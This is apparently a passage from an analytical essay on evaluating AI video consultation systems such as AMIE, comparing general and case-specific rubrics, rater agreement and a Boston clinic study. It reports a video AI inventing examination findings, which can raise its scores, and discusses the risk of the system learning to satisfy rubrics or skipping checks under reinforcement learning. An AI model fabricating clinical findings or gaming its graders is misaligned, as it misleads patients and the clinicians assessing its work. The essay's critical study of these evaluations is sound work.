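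To separate the two explanations, researchers could add one question to TelePACES: "To what extent did the doctor screen for red flags?" Reviewers could then score the same recordings with that question and with the case-specific criteria. In the depression case, almost any physician would notice that the doctor hadn't asked about self-harm, so the general question would probably be enough. With shingles, fewer reviewers might think of the other infections the doctor should have ruled out, and a written criterion would help more. Shah and colleagues' study can't show how often each situation arises.

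### Invented findings

Neither form had an item for invented examination findings. A resident could have deducted marks for them under the TelePACES question about giving accurate information, or under the case-specific anchors for examination. But under those anchors, a doctor who skips a test gets a zero whether they say nothing about it or make up the result.

An invented finding can even raise the case-specific score. The system invents signs that usually accompany the disease it suspects, and the case writers will often have given the patient those same signs. A correct guess supports the correct diagnosis and helps earn the points for clinical reasoning.

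Doctors, like video AI, sometimes report physical signs that aren't there. Medical examiners have known about this for years and wrote it into their general form. Candidates who report such signs fail the skill of identifying physical signs, which MRCP(UK)'s *How can I prepare to succeed in PACES?* describes as one of the most common reasons for failing the exam. Before the candidates arrive, examiners discuss which signs someone might "invent" and how to mark them.

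Even under the PACES rule, which penalises candidates for reporting signs that are absent, a candidate who guesses a sign correctly without checking would pass on that skill and could lose marks only for poor examination technique. The Royal Colleges' calibration record at least has a space for the parts of the examination that the candidate must perform.

It is easy to write a general question about whether a system made up information. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists use a form adapted from the first AMIE study to flag any symptoms, facts or history that the system attributed to a patient who never mentioned them. For video calls, Shah and colleagues recommend that AI systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred. They also suggest linking each conclusion to the moment in the recording that supports it,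 which would let reviewers check the evidence instead of deciding whether a finding sounds right.

### Did two residents agree?

For the ten cases with two actors, the researchers checked whether the two residents ranked the PCP, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime in the same order. The table lists values of tau-b, the version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties.

| Case-specific score | Tau-b | TelePACES item | Tau-b |
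|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.915 | Family history | 0.862 |
| History taking | 0.878 | Past medical history | 0.728 |
| Red flags | 0.713 | Differential diagnosis | 0.710 |
| Physical examination | 0.712 | Accurate explanation | 0.657 |
| Communication and counselling | 0.609 | Management plan | 0.641 |
| Treatment steps | 0.590 | Systems review | 0.573 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.552 | Checking understanding | 0.548 |
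| Triage | 0.545 | Empathy | 0.438 |
| | | Professional explanation | 0.352 |
| | | Patient welfare | 0.352 |
| | | Comprehensive explanation | 0.331 |
| | | Structured explanation | 0.227 |
| | | Clear explanation | 0.144 |
| | | Addressing concerns | −0.063 |

The case-specific scores range from 0.545 to 0.915, and the TelePACES items from −0.063 to 0.862. Shah and colleagues conclude that narrower criteria tied to specific behaviour were more reproducible than several of the broader ratings.

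The top figure, 0.915, is less precise than it looks. The values appear to be averages over the ten cases, each with only three arms to rank. An average of 0.915 would result if the residents agreed completely in eight cases, ranked one pair in opposite orders in the ninth, and differed in the tenth only because one of them gave two arms the same score.

If both residents ranked the arms at random, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.64 for a single case and 0.64/√10, or about 0.20, for the average over ten cases. That average would fall between about −0.4 and 0.4 roughly 95% of the time. Six of the 14 TelePACES items have averages in that range, so the study provides no good evidence of agreement on them, though it doesn't rule agreement out.

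The three arms also differed greatly in quality, with case-specific totals of 85%, 69% and 35%. Two residents could easily agree on that order while disagreeing about how good each consultation was. Developers often need to compare AI systems of similar quality, which would be much harder to tell apart. The low value for triage may partly reflect this difficulty, since the physicians and AI co-clinician had the same average.

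### Totals, single questions and separate calls

Comparing 0.915 with the TelePACES items is unfair because 0.915 is for a total score and the items are single questions. The shoulder rubric, for example, has 14 criteria, so a resident's odd mark on one of them has little effect on the total. Each TelePACES item is a single rating out of five, so no other marks dilute an odd one. The researchers could also have calculated tau for a TelePACES total, but they didn't publish one.

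A fairer comparison matches individual case-specific domains with the TelePACES items closest to them in subject. Tau was 0.710 for the TelePACES item on differential diagnosis and 0.552 for case-specific clinical reasoning. It was 0.641 for the TelePACES item on the management plan, compared with 0.590 for case-specific treatment steps and 0.545 for triage. TelePACES did at least as well in these comparisons, but the differences are too small to mean much with ten cases.

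The five TelePACES items on history, diagnosis and management averaged 0.70, and the seven case-specific domains averaged 0.66. Most of the disagreement came from the other nine TelePACES items, which cover explanation, empathy and other aspects of how the doctor dealt with the patient. These averaged 0.33, compared with 0.61 for case-specific communication.

The reliability data therefore favour case-specific criteria most clearly for communication. Two residents can probably agree on whether a doctor explained a shoulder injury and its healing time, but they may disagree about what counts as a clear or well-structured explanation.

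All of these figures also mix disagreement between reviewers with differences between calls. The second resident played the same patient in a new set of calls and scored those, rather than scoring the first resident's recording. AI co-clinician may have asked different questions the second time, and the resident may have acted the part differently. In the scribe study, by contrast, Shah, Hines and colleagues compared two clinicians' rubrics on the same notes.

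High values are more impressive because the ranking held up with a new actor and new conversations. Low values are harder to interpret. If a patient is anxious in one call and calm in the other, the doctor may handle the patient's concerns well in one and badly in the other, and two accurate reviewers would then give different marks.

Shah and colleagues recommend using several reviewers in future studies, but they could already do this with their recordings of the calls. Two physicians who hadn't acted in the study could independently score each recording, one form at a time. That would measure agreement between reviewers and show whether TelePACES scores miss more when the reviewer hasn't also filled in a case-specific rubric.

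## August 2026 onward: independent raters, 100 scenarios and real clinics

In Google's next video study, by Nagda and colleagues, 15 professional actors played the patients, and 20 physicians who had taken no part in the calls scored the recordings. The study tested AMIE (Video), a new version of AMIE. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) announced the results on August 11 in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. The AI led on both kinds of score, whereas physicians had led on both in the AI co-clinician study in May.

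### Three hundred consultations

Actors played each of 100 scenarios three times, once with AMIE (Video), once with AMIE over text chat, and once with one of ten PCPs on a video call. The physicians kept their cameras off because AMIE has no face. In ten of the scenarios, the complaint had already cleared up.

For each scenario, one evaluator scored all three consultations in random order, using both a general form and the scenario's own 20-point rubric. Nobody told the evaluators which consultations were AMIE's, although its synthetic voice must have been a strong clue.

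Every rubric covers the same five domains. This table shows how the gastritis rubric divides its 20 points, followed by the average scores over all 100 scenarios. It includes only some of the general form's 36 measures.

| | Points (gastritis) | AMIE (Video) | AMIE (Text) | PCPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case-specific rubric** | | | | |
| History taking | 6 | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Perception and examination | 4 | 74% | 41% | 47% |
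| Reasoning and diagnosis | 4 | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Treatment and management | 4 | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Communication | 2 | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Overall | 20 | 83% | 75% | 68% |
| **General form** | | | | |
| Guiding the examination | | 72% | 51% | 39% |
| Using live video | | 77% | 30% | 51% |
| Past medical history | | 89% | 91% | 85% |
| Structured explanation | | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| Empathy | | 82% | 79% | 71% |
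| Average of the 16 PACES questions | | 89% | 86% | 78% |

In the gastritis case, the four points for perception and examination are for correctly observing where the patient points, assessing her visible discomfort, checking for signs such as pallor, and noting that she isn't in severe distress. A doctor can do most of this silently, but the evaluators could credit only what they found in the recording or in the questionnaire afterwards, which asked about visual and audible cues.

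AMIE produced several drafts of its questionnaire answers and combined them, so it may well have recorded more of its findings than a physician did. Some of its 27-point lead in this domain could therefore reflect better notes. To avoid this problem, the May study required that reviewers be able to check every criterion from the recording alone.

### Did the new questions make the forms agree?

Excluding the general form's new questions about live video and guided examination, AMIE (Video) scored higher than the physicians on 33 of 34 measures and tied on the other. Of those 33 differences, 24 were statistically significant. The new questions therefore can't explain why both forms favoured AMIE (Video).

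Because of the new questions, the forms agree about where AMIE's lead was largest. Without them, the biggest gap on the general form would have been 18 points, for structured explanations. Someone who saw only those results would have concluded that AMIE's main advantage was how well it organized its explanations.

The text version of AMIE couldn't see or hear the patient. Removing video lowered the average PACES score by only three points but the case-specific total by eight. If the other rubrics had the same weights as the gastritis one, about four-fifths of the eight-point drop came from perception and examination. None of the other four domains differed significantly between the two versions.

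The two new general questions detected the loss of video as well as the case-specific rubrics did. Their average was 74.5% for AMIE (Video), 40.5% for AMIE (Text) and 45% for the physicians, compared with case-specific scores for perception and examination of 74%, 41% and 47%. This is good evidence that TelePACES missed the examination problems in May largely because it had no questions about them. The evidence would be stronger if different people had filled in the two forms.

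AMIE (Text) beat the physicians at guiding examinations but trailed them on the case-specific domain, probably because that domain combines examining with observing. This is the one disagreement that the average hides. Evaluators also gave AMIE (Text) 30%, or about 2.2 out of 5, for its use of live video, although it had no video. Some must have given credit for something else, perhaps for asking patients to describe what a camera would have shown.

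The evaluators also judged whether the doctor had made anything up, another question missing from the May form. They found nothing made up in 93% of AMIE's cases and the same share of the physicians' cases. That is reassuring after the invented examination findings in May, provided that the evaluators noticed such inventions.

The scores are less informative about red flags, which are now only a small part of history taking. AMIE's higher history-taking score therefore doesn't show that it has stopped missing red flags. Some evaluators noted cases where it didn't advise the patient about red-flag signs.

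### From 17 points behind to 15 ahead

| Case-specific total | May 2026 | August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's video AI | 69% | 83% | +14 |
| PCPs | 85% | 68% | −17 |

Slightly more than half of the turnaround came from the physicians' lower score. The two studies used different cases and rubrics, so this split is approximate, but it means a better AI system is only part of the explanation.

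The system did change a great deal. AMIE (Video) adds a Perception Agent to the talking and planning agents of AI co-clinician. This agent watches a longer stretch of video than the talking agent and keeps a running list of what it has seen and heard. If a patient coughs at the start of the call, the cough is still on the list ten minutes later. The agents also work in parallel, so the patient doesn't have to wait for the planner to finish.

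Nagda and colleagues compared the old and new designs in simulated consultations based on the 20 May cases. Average response time fell from 21.4 to 2.6 seconds. The new design also scored higher, even though the researchers had given the old one a newer language model. At least part of the improvement therefore came from the design.

The results for past medical history also point to a real improvement in Google's AI. It rose from 39% to 89%, while the physicians fell from 93% to 85%. More lenient evaluators or easier cases would probably have raised both figures.

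The physicians were different too. Shah and colleagues warned that their three academic internists might not represent ordinary practice. The ten physicians in the August study, eight of them family physicians, had one to nine years of experience since residency, averaging 4.5. They may have been less skilled at this kind of consultation, or more like the doctors a typical patient would see.

Changing the raters could have lowered the physicians' scores even if their work was equally good. Some of the residents who rated in May might have been scoring senior colleagues, whereas the August evaluators averaged 15 years since residency and were mostly scoring less experienced doctors. The physicians' empathy score fell from 93% to 71%, which seems a lot to attribute to the doctors alone.

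The change in cases is the hardest to assess. Both sets emphasised things a doctor could see or test on video, but the August set was five times as large and included patients whose symptoms had gone away.

Researchers could separate the effect of the raters without new calls by having the August evaluators score the May recordings and comparing their marks with the residents'. Separating the effect of the physicians would require new calls in which both groups of doctors see the same patients.

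### Thoroughness again

The physicians may have scored low on examination because they didn't need to examine as much. An old complaint about checklists is that they penalise experts for taking shortcuts, which may have happened to the family physicians in 1999.

Nagda and colleagues accept that this is possible. They note that the physicians often asked questions instead of having patients perform examination manoeuvres, perhaps because the physicians were used to examining people in person. They call for more research on whether the extra manoeuvres are necessary and how much they contribute to the diagnosis, given the time and effort they require of patients.

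The researchers' results suggest that the manoeuvres contributed little to the diagnosis in these scenarios. AMIE (Video) put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases and AMIE (Text) in 90%, even though their scores for perception and examination differed by 33 points. The researchers hadn't designed the cases to be impossible to diagnose over text, and older research suggests that the history alone is enough to diagnose most outpatients.

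A physician might also have had a good reason to skip an examination. Pressing on your own stomach while a doctor watches is a poor substitute for having the doctor do it. A physician who asked the patient to come in to be examined could lose points under perception and examination for a sensible decision.

But the complaint explains only part of AMIE's lead. If perception and examination were left out and the gastritis weights kept, AMIE (Video) would still score 85% and the physicians 74%. The physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 77% of cases, so already knowing the answer doesn't explain their shorter examinations.

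AMIE's calls weren't longer either, averaging 8.9 minutes compared with 9.3 for the physicians. AMIE avoided inappropriate tests in 88% of cases and the physicians in 79%, but the difference wasn't significant.

AMIE's extra drafts could also have helped its scores for diagnosis and treatment, because those depended partly on the questionnaire. A physician who thought of an ulcer but didn't write it down might have lost points for reasoning. Evaluators could test this by scoring some consultations from the recording alone.

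The ten patients whose complaints had cleared up would be a better test of whether AMIE is unnecessarily thorough, but Nagda and colleagues don't report separate scores for them. If AMIE put these patients through the same manoeuvres and recommended more follow-up than they needed, its high examination scores would be less impressive.

### Practising with the marking scheme

Google's developers also used the May cases to develop AMIE (Video). They ran successive versions of the system against Gemini 3 Flash, which played the 20 patients, while another copy of the model used the May rubrics to grade the conversations. They then used the results to adjust the system's prompts and design, concentrating on response time, active examination and complete histories.

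Two of these three priorities were weaknesses that the May scores had exposed. A detailed rubric is useful for finding and fixing such weaknesses, and a total score would have given the developers much less guidance. The danger is that the system learns to satisfy the rubric instead of becoming a better doctor, much as students adapt their technique to a checklist.

The main study used 100 new scenarios, so AMIE couldn't benefit from having practised on the same patients. Humans did the scoring, so AMIE had to earn good ratings from physicians as well as from a related language model.

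Neither protection removes the advantage of knowing what kinds of behaviour earn points. The new rubrics followed the May approach and again rewarded guided examination. A system that had learned to suggest a manoeuvre in almost every call would gain points in new cases whether or not the manoeuvre was useful. The physicians also practised on 20 pilot scenarios, but to get used to the interface and procedure.

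AMIE also led on the general form, which makes it less likely that it succeeded only by collecting checklist points, although the same evaluator completed both forms. Rubrics written by clinicians who hadn't seen the May ones, perhaps at a different hospital, would provide a more independent check. These clinicians could decide what mattered in each case without knowing what the developers had been trying to improve.

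Nagda and colleagues also suggest using the simulated patients and scoring criteria for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results. Gaps in the rubric would then matter more. If no criterion covered asking about kidney disease before recommending a painkiller, the model would not be rewarded for asking and might learn to skip the question to save time.

### The pilot's automated scores

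Before the main study, a pilot compared AMIE and the physicians over text, audio and video in 20 other scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash scored the transcripts and questionnaires with the case-specific rubrics, and no human evaluators took part.

| Automated score | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 72% | 74% | 80% |
| PCPs | 56% | 67% | 69% |

The physicians gained 11 points from talking instead of typing, while AMIE gained about one. This supports the suspicion that the earlier text-chat studies underestimated physicians, though the confidence intervals are wide with only 20 cases. One of AMIE's apparent advantages also did not hold for treatment, where the physicians scored 68% on video and AMIE scored 63%.

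The video scores are close to the 83% and 68% that human evaluators gave in the main study, but the scenarios were different, so the similarity is little evidence that the model grades like a physician. The model also couldn't watch the calls, so it judged perception and examination from what people said and wrote. Nagda and colleagues warn that automated scores may not match those of clinicians, and they used them mainly to see whether changes to the system helped.

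A separate set of 500 short tests exposed weaknesses that actors would have struggled to reveal. Some used acted clips and others real patients' videos from YouTube and Reddit. A language model scored AMIE's response to each clip against criteria written for that clip. AMIE averaged 59% overall but only 3% on nystagmus, an involuntary flickering of the eyes that can indicate a problem in the brain or inner ear. It scored 24% on tremors and 29% on reading a patient's mood and expression.

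The main study included only signs that actors could portray, which excluded signs like nystagmus (flickering eyes) that most people can't produce on demand. Its case-specific rubrics couldn't test for these signs, so AMIE's 74% for perception and examination doesn't apply to patients who have them.

### One evaluator per scenario

The August study used independent raters, as the May study had not, but the paper reports no inter-rater reliability for either form.

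Using the same evaluator for all three consultations in a scenario keeps uniform strictness from affecting the comparison. If an evaluator takes ten points off everyone, AMIE's lead stays the same. But an evaluator who likes long, orderly explanations will favour AMIE in every scenario they score, and with only one evaluator per scenario, the study can't show whether another would disagree. The 20 evaluators scored five scenarios each on average, so one person's preferences could affect several results.

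This also limits what the study can add to the argument over the two forms. Shah and colleagues found low agreement on general questions about communication, and the August evaluators rated AMIE above the physicians on all of these questions. The actors rated the physicians slightly higher for building rapport and partnership, although those differences weren't significant. A second evaluator would help to show whether the actors and evaluators disagreed about rapport because of their different roles or because of individual taste.

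A second evaluator could measure agreement without repeating the study by scoring all three consultations for 20 of the scenarios. The panel had already scored 300 consultations, so scoring these 60 again would be a small addition, taking 30 hours at half an hour each.

### A hundred patients in Boston

The closest evidence on whether high scores lead to good care comes from a clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients chat with an earlier, text-only version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses. The patient's doctor or nurse practitioner then received the transcript and a summary.

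A physician watched every chat live, ready to stop it for any of four reasons: a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, potential clinical harm, or the patient's own request. None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is statistically compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

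A safety stop is also a much cruder measure than a red-flag criterion. In one chat, the supervising physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. In another, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. Neither counted as a stop, but AMIE might well have lost points for both under a case-specific rubric.

Brodeur and colleagues scored the conversations with the same general forms as the earlier AMIE studies. Three physicians rated each conversation, and the researchers used the median. The ratings were overwhelmingly favourable, which makes it hard to use them to tell better conversations from worse ones. In 43 of 98 cases, the physicians decided it was fine that AMIE had not asked about family history. They were in effect adapting the general form to each patient, which a case-specific rubric does in advance.

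The patients gave AMIE lower ratings than the physicians did on all four questions both groups answered, including empathy. They also tended to give lower ratings than actors did in previous AMIE studies. An actor's high rating for empathy may therefore be a poor guide to how someone who is ill will feel.

### Final diagnoses and practical plans

Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed the patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%. In the August simulations, AMIE (Text) put the correct diagnosis first in 90% of cases. The 56% and 90% aren't directly comparable, because AMIE (Text) was a newer version and the simulated patients, unlike real ones, followed scripts written around one intended diagnosis.

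The final diagnosis wasn't entirely independent of AMIE either. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed it, so it rested on clinical judgement. Their clinicians had access to AMIE's suggestions, which may have influenced that judgement.

Physicians who didn't know where each plan came from rated AMIE's management plans about as appropriate and safe as the clinic's, but rated the clinic's significantly higher for practicality and cost-effectiveness. Neither TelePACES nor the gastritis rubric includes cost, so a system could do very well on both and still recommend needlessly expensive care. The comparison wasn't quite fair to AMIE, which couldn't examine the patients or read their medical records.

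In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge that the study had no control group and can't support numerical claims about how much AMIE improves care. The study also didn't test whether patients with higher-scoring conversations did better afterwards.

Researchers could test case-specific rubrics on the existing transcripts. Clinicians who hadn't read the chats could use each patient's final diagnosis to write a rubric, and others could score the chats with it. If the rubrics work, chats with the ten patients whose diagnosis AMIE missed should score lower for history taking than chats with the other 88. With only ten misses, though, the study could detect just a large difference.

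### A nationwide trial

A much larger test may come from Google's partnership with Included Health, an American healthcare company. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced the trial in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Subject to ethics approval, it will recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare AI in virtual care with standard clinical practice. Schaekermann and Chen say the trial aims to understand the AI's capabilities and limitations, but they don't specify the number of patients or the outcomes.

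Random assignment could show whether the AI changed patients' care, which the Boston study couldn't do. To validate either kind of score, researchers would also need to score the conversations both ways and test which score better predicts outcomes such as a missed diagnosis or an unexpected trip to hospital.

Bad outcomes are probably rare, so this would take many patients but not necessarily many hours of scoring. If one consultation in 100 led to a missed serious diagnosis, there would be about 50 such cases among 5,000 consultations. Instead of scoring all 5,000, reviewers could score those 50 and 200 randomly chosen others, without knowing which were which.
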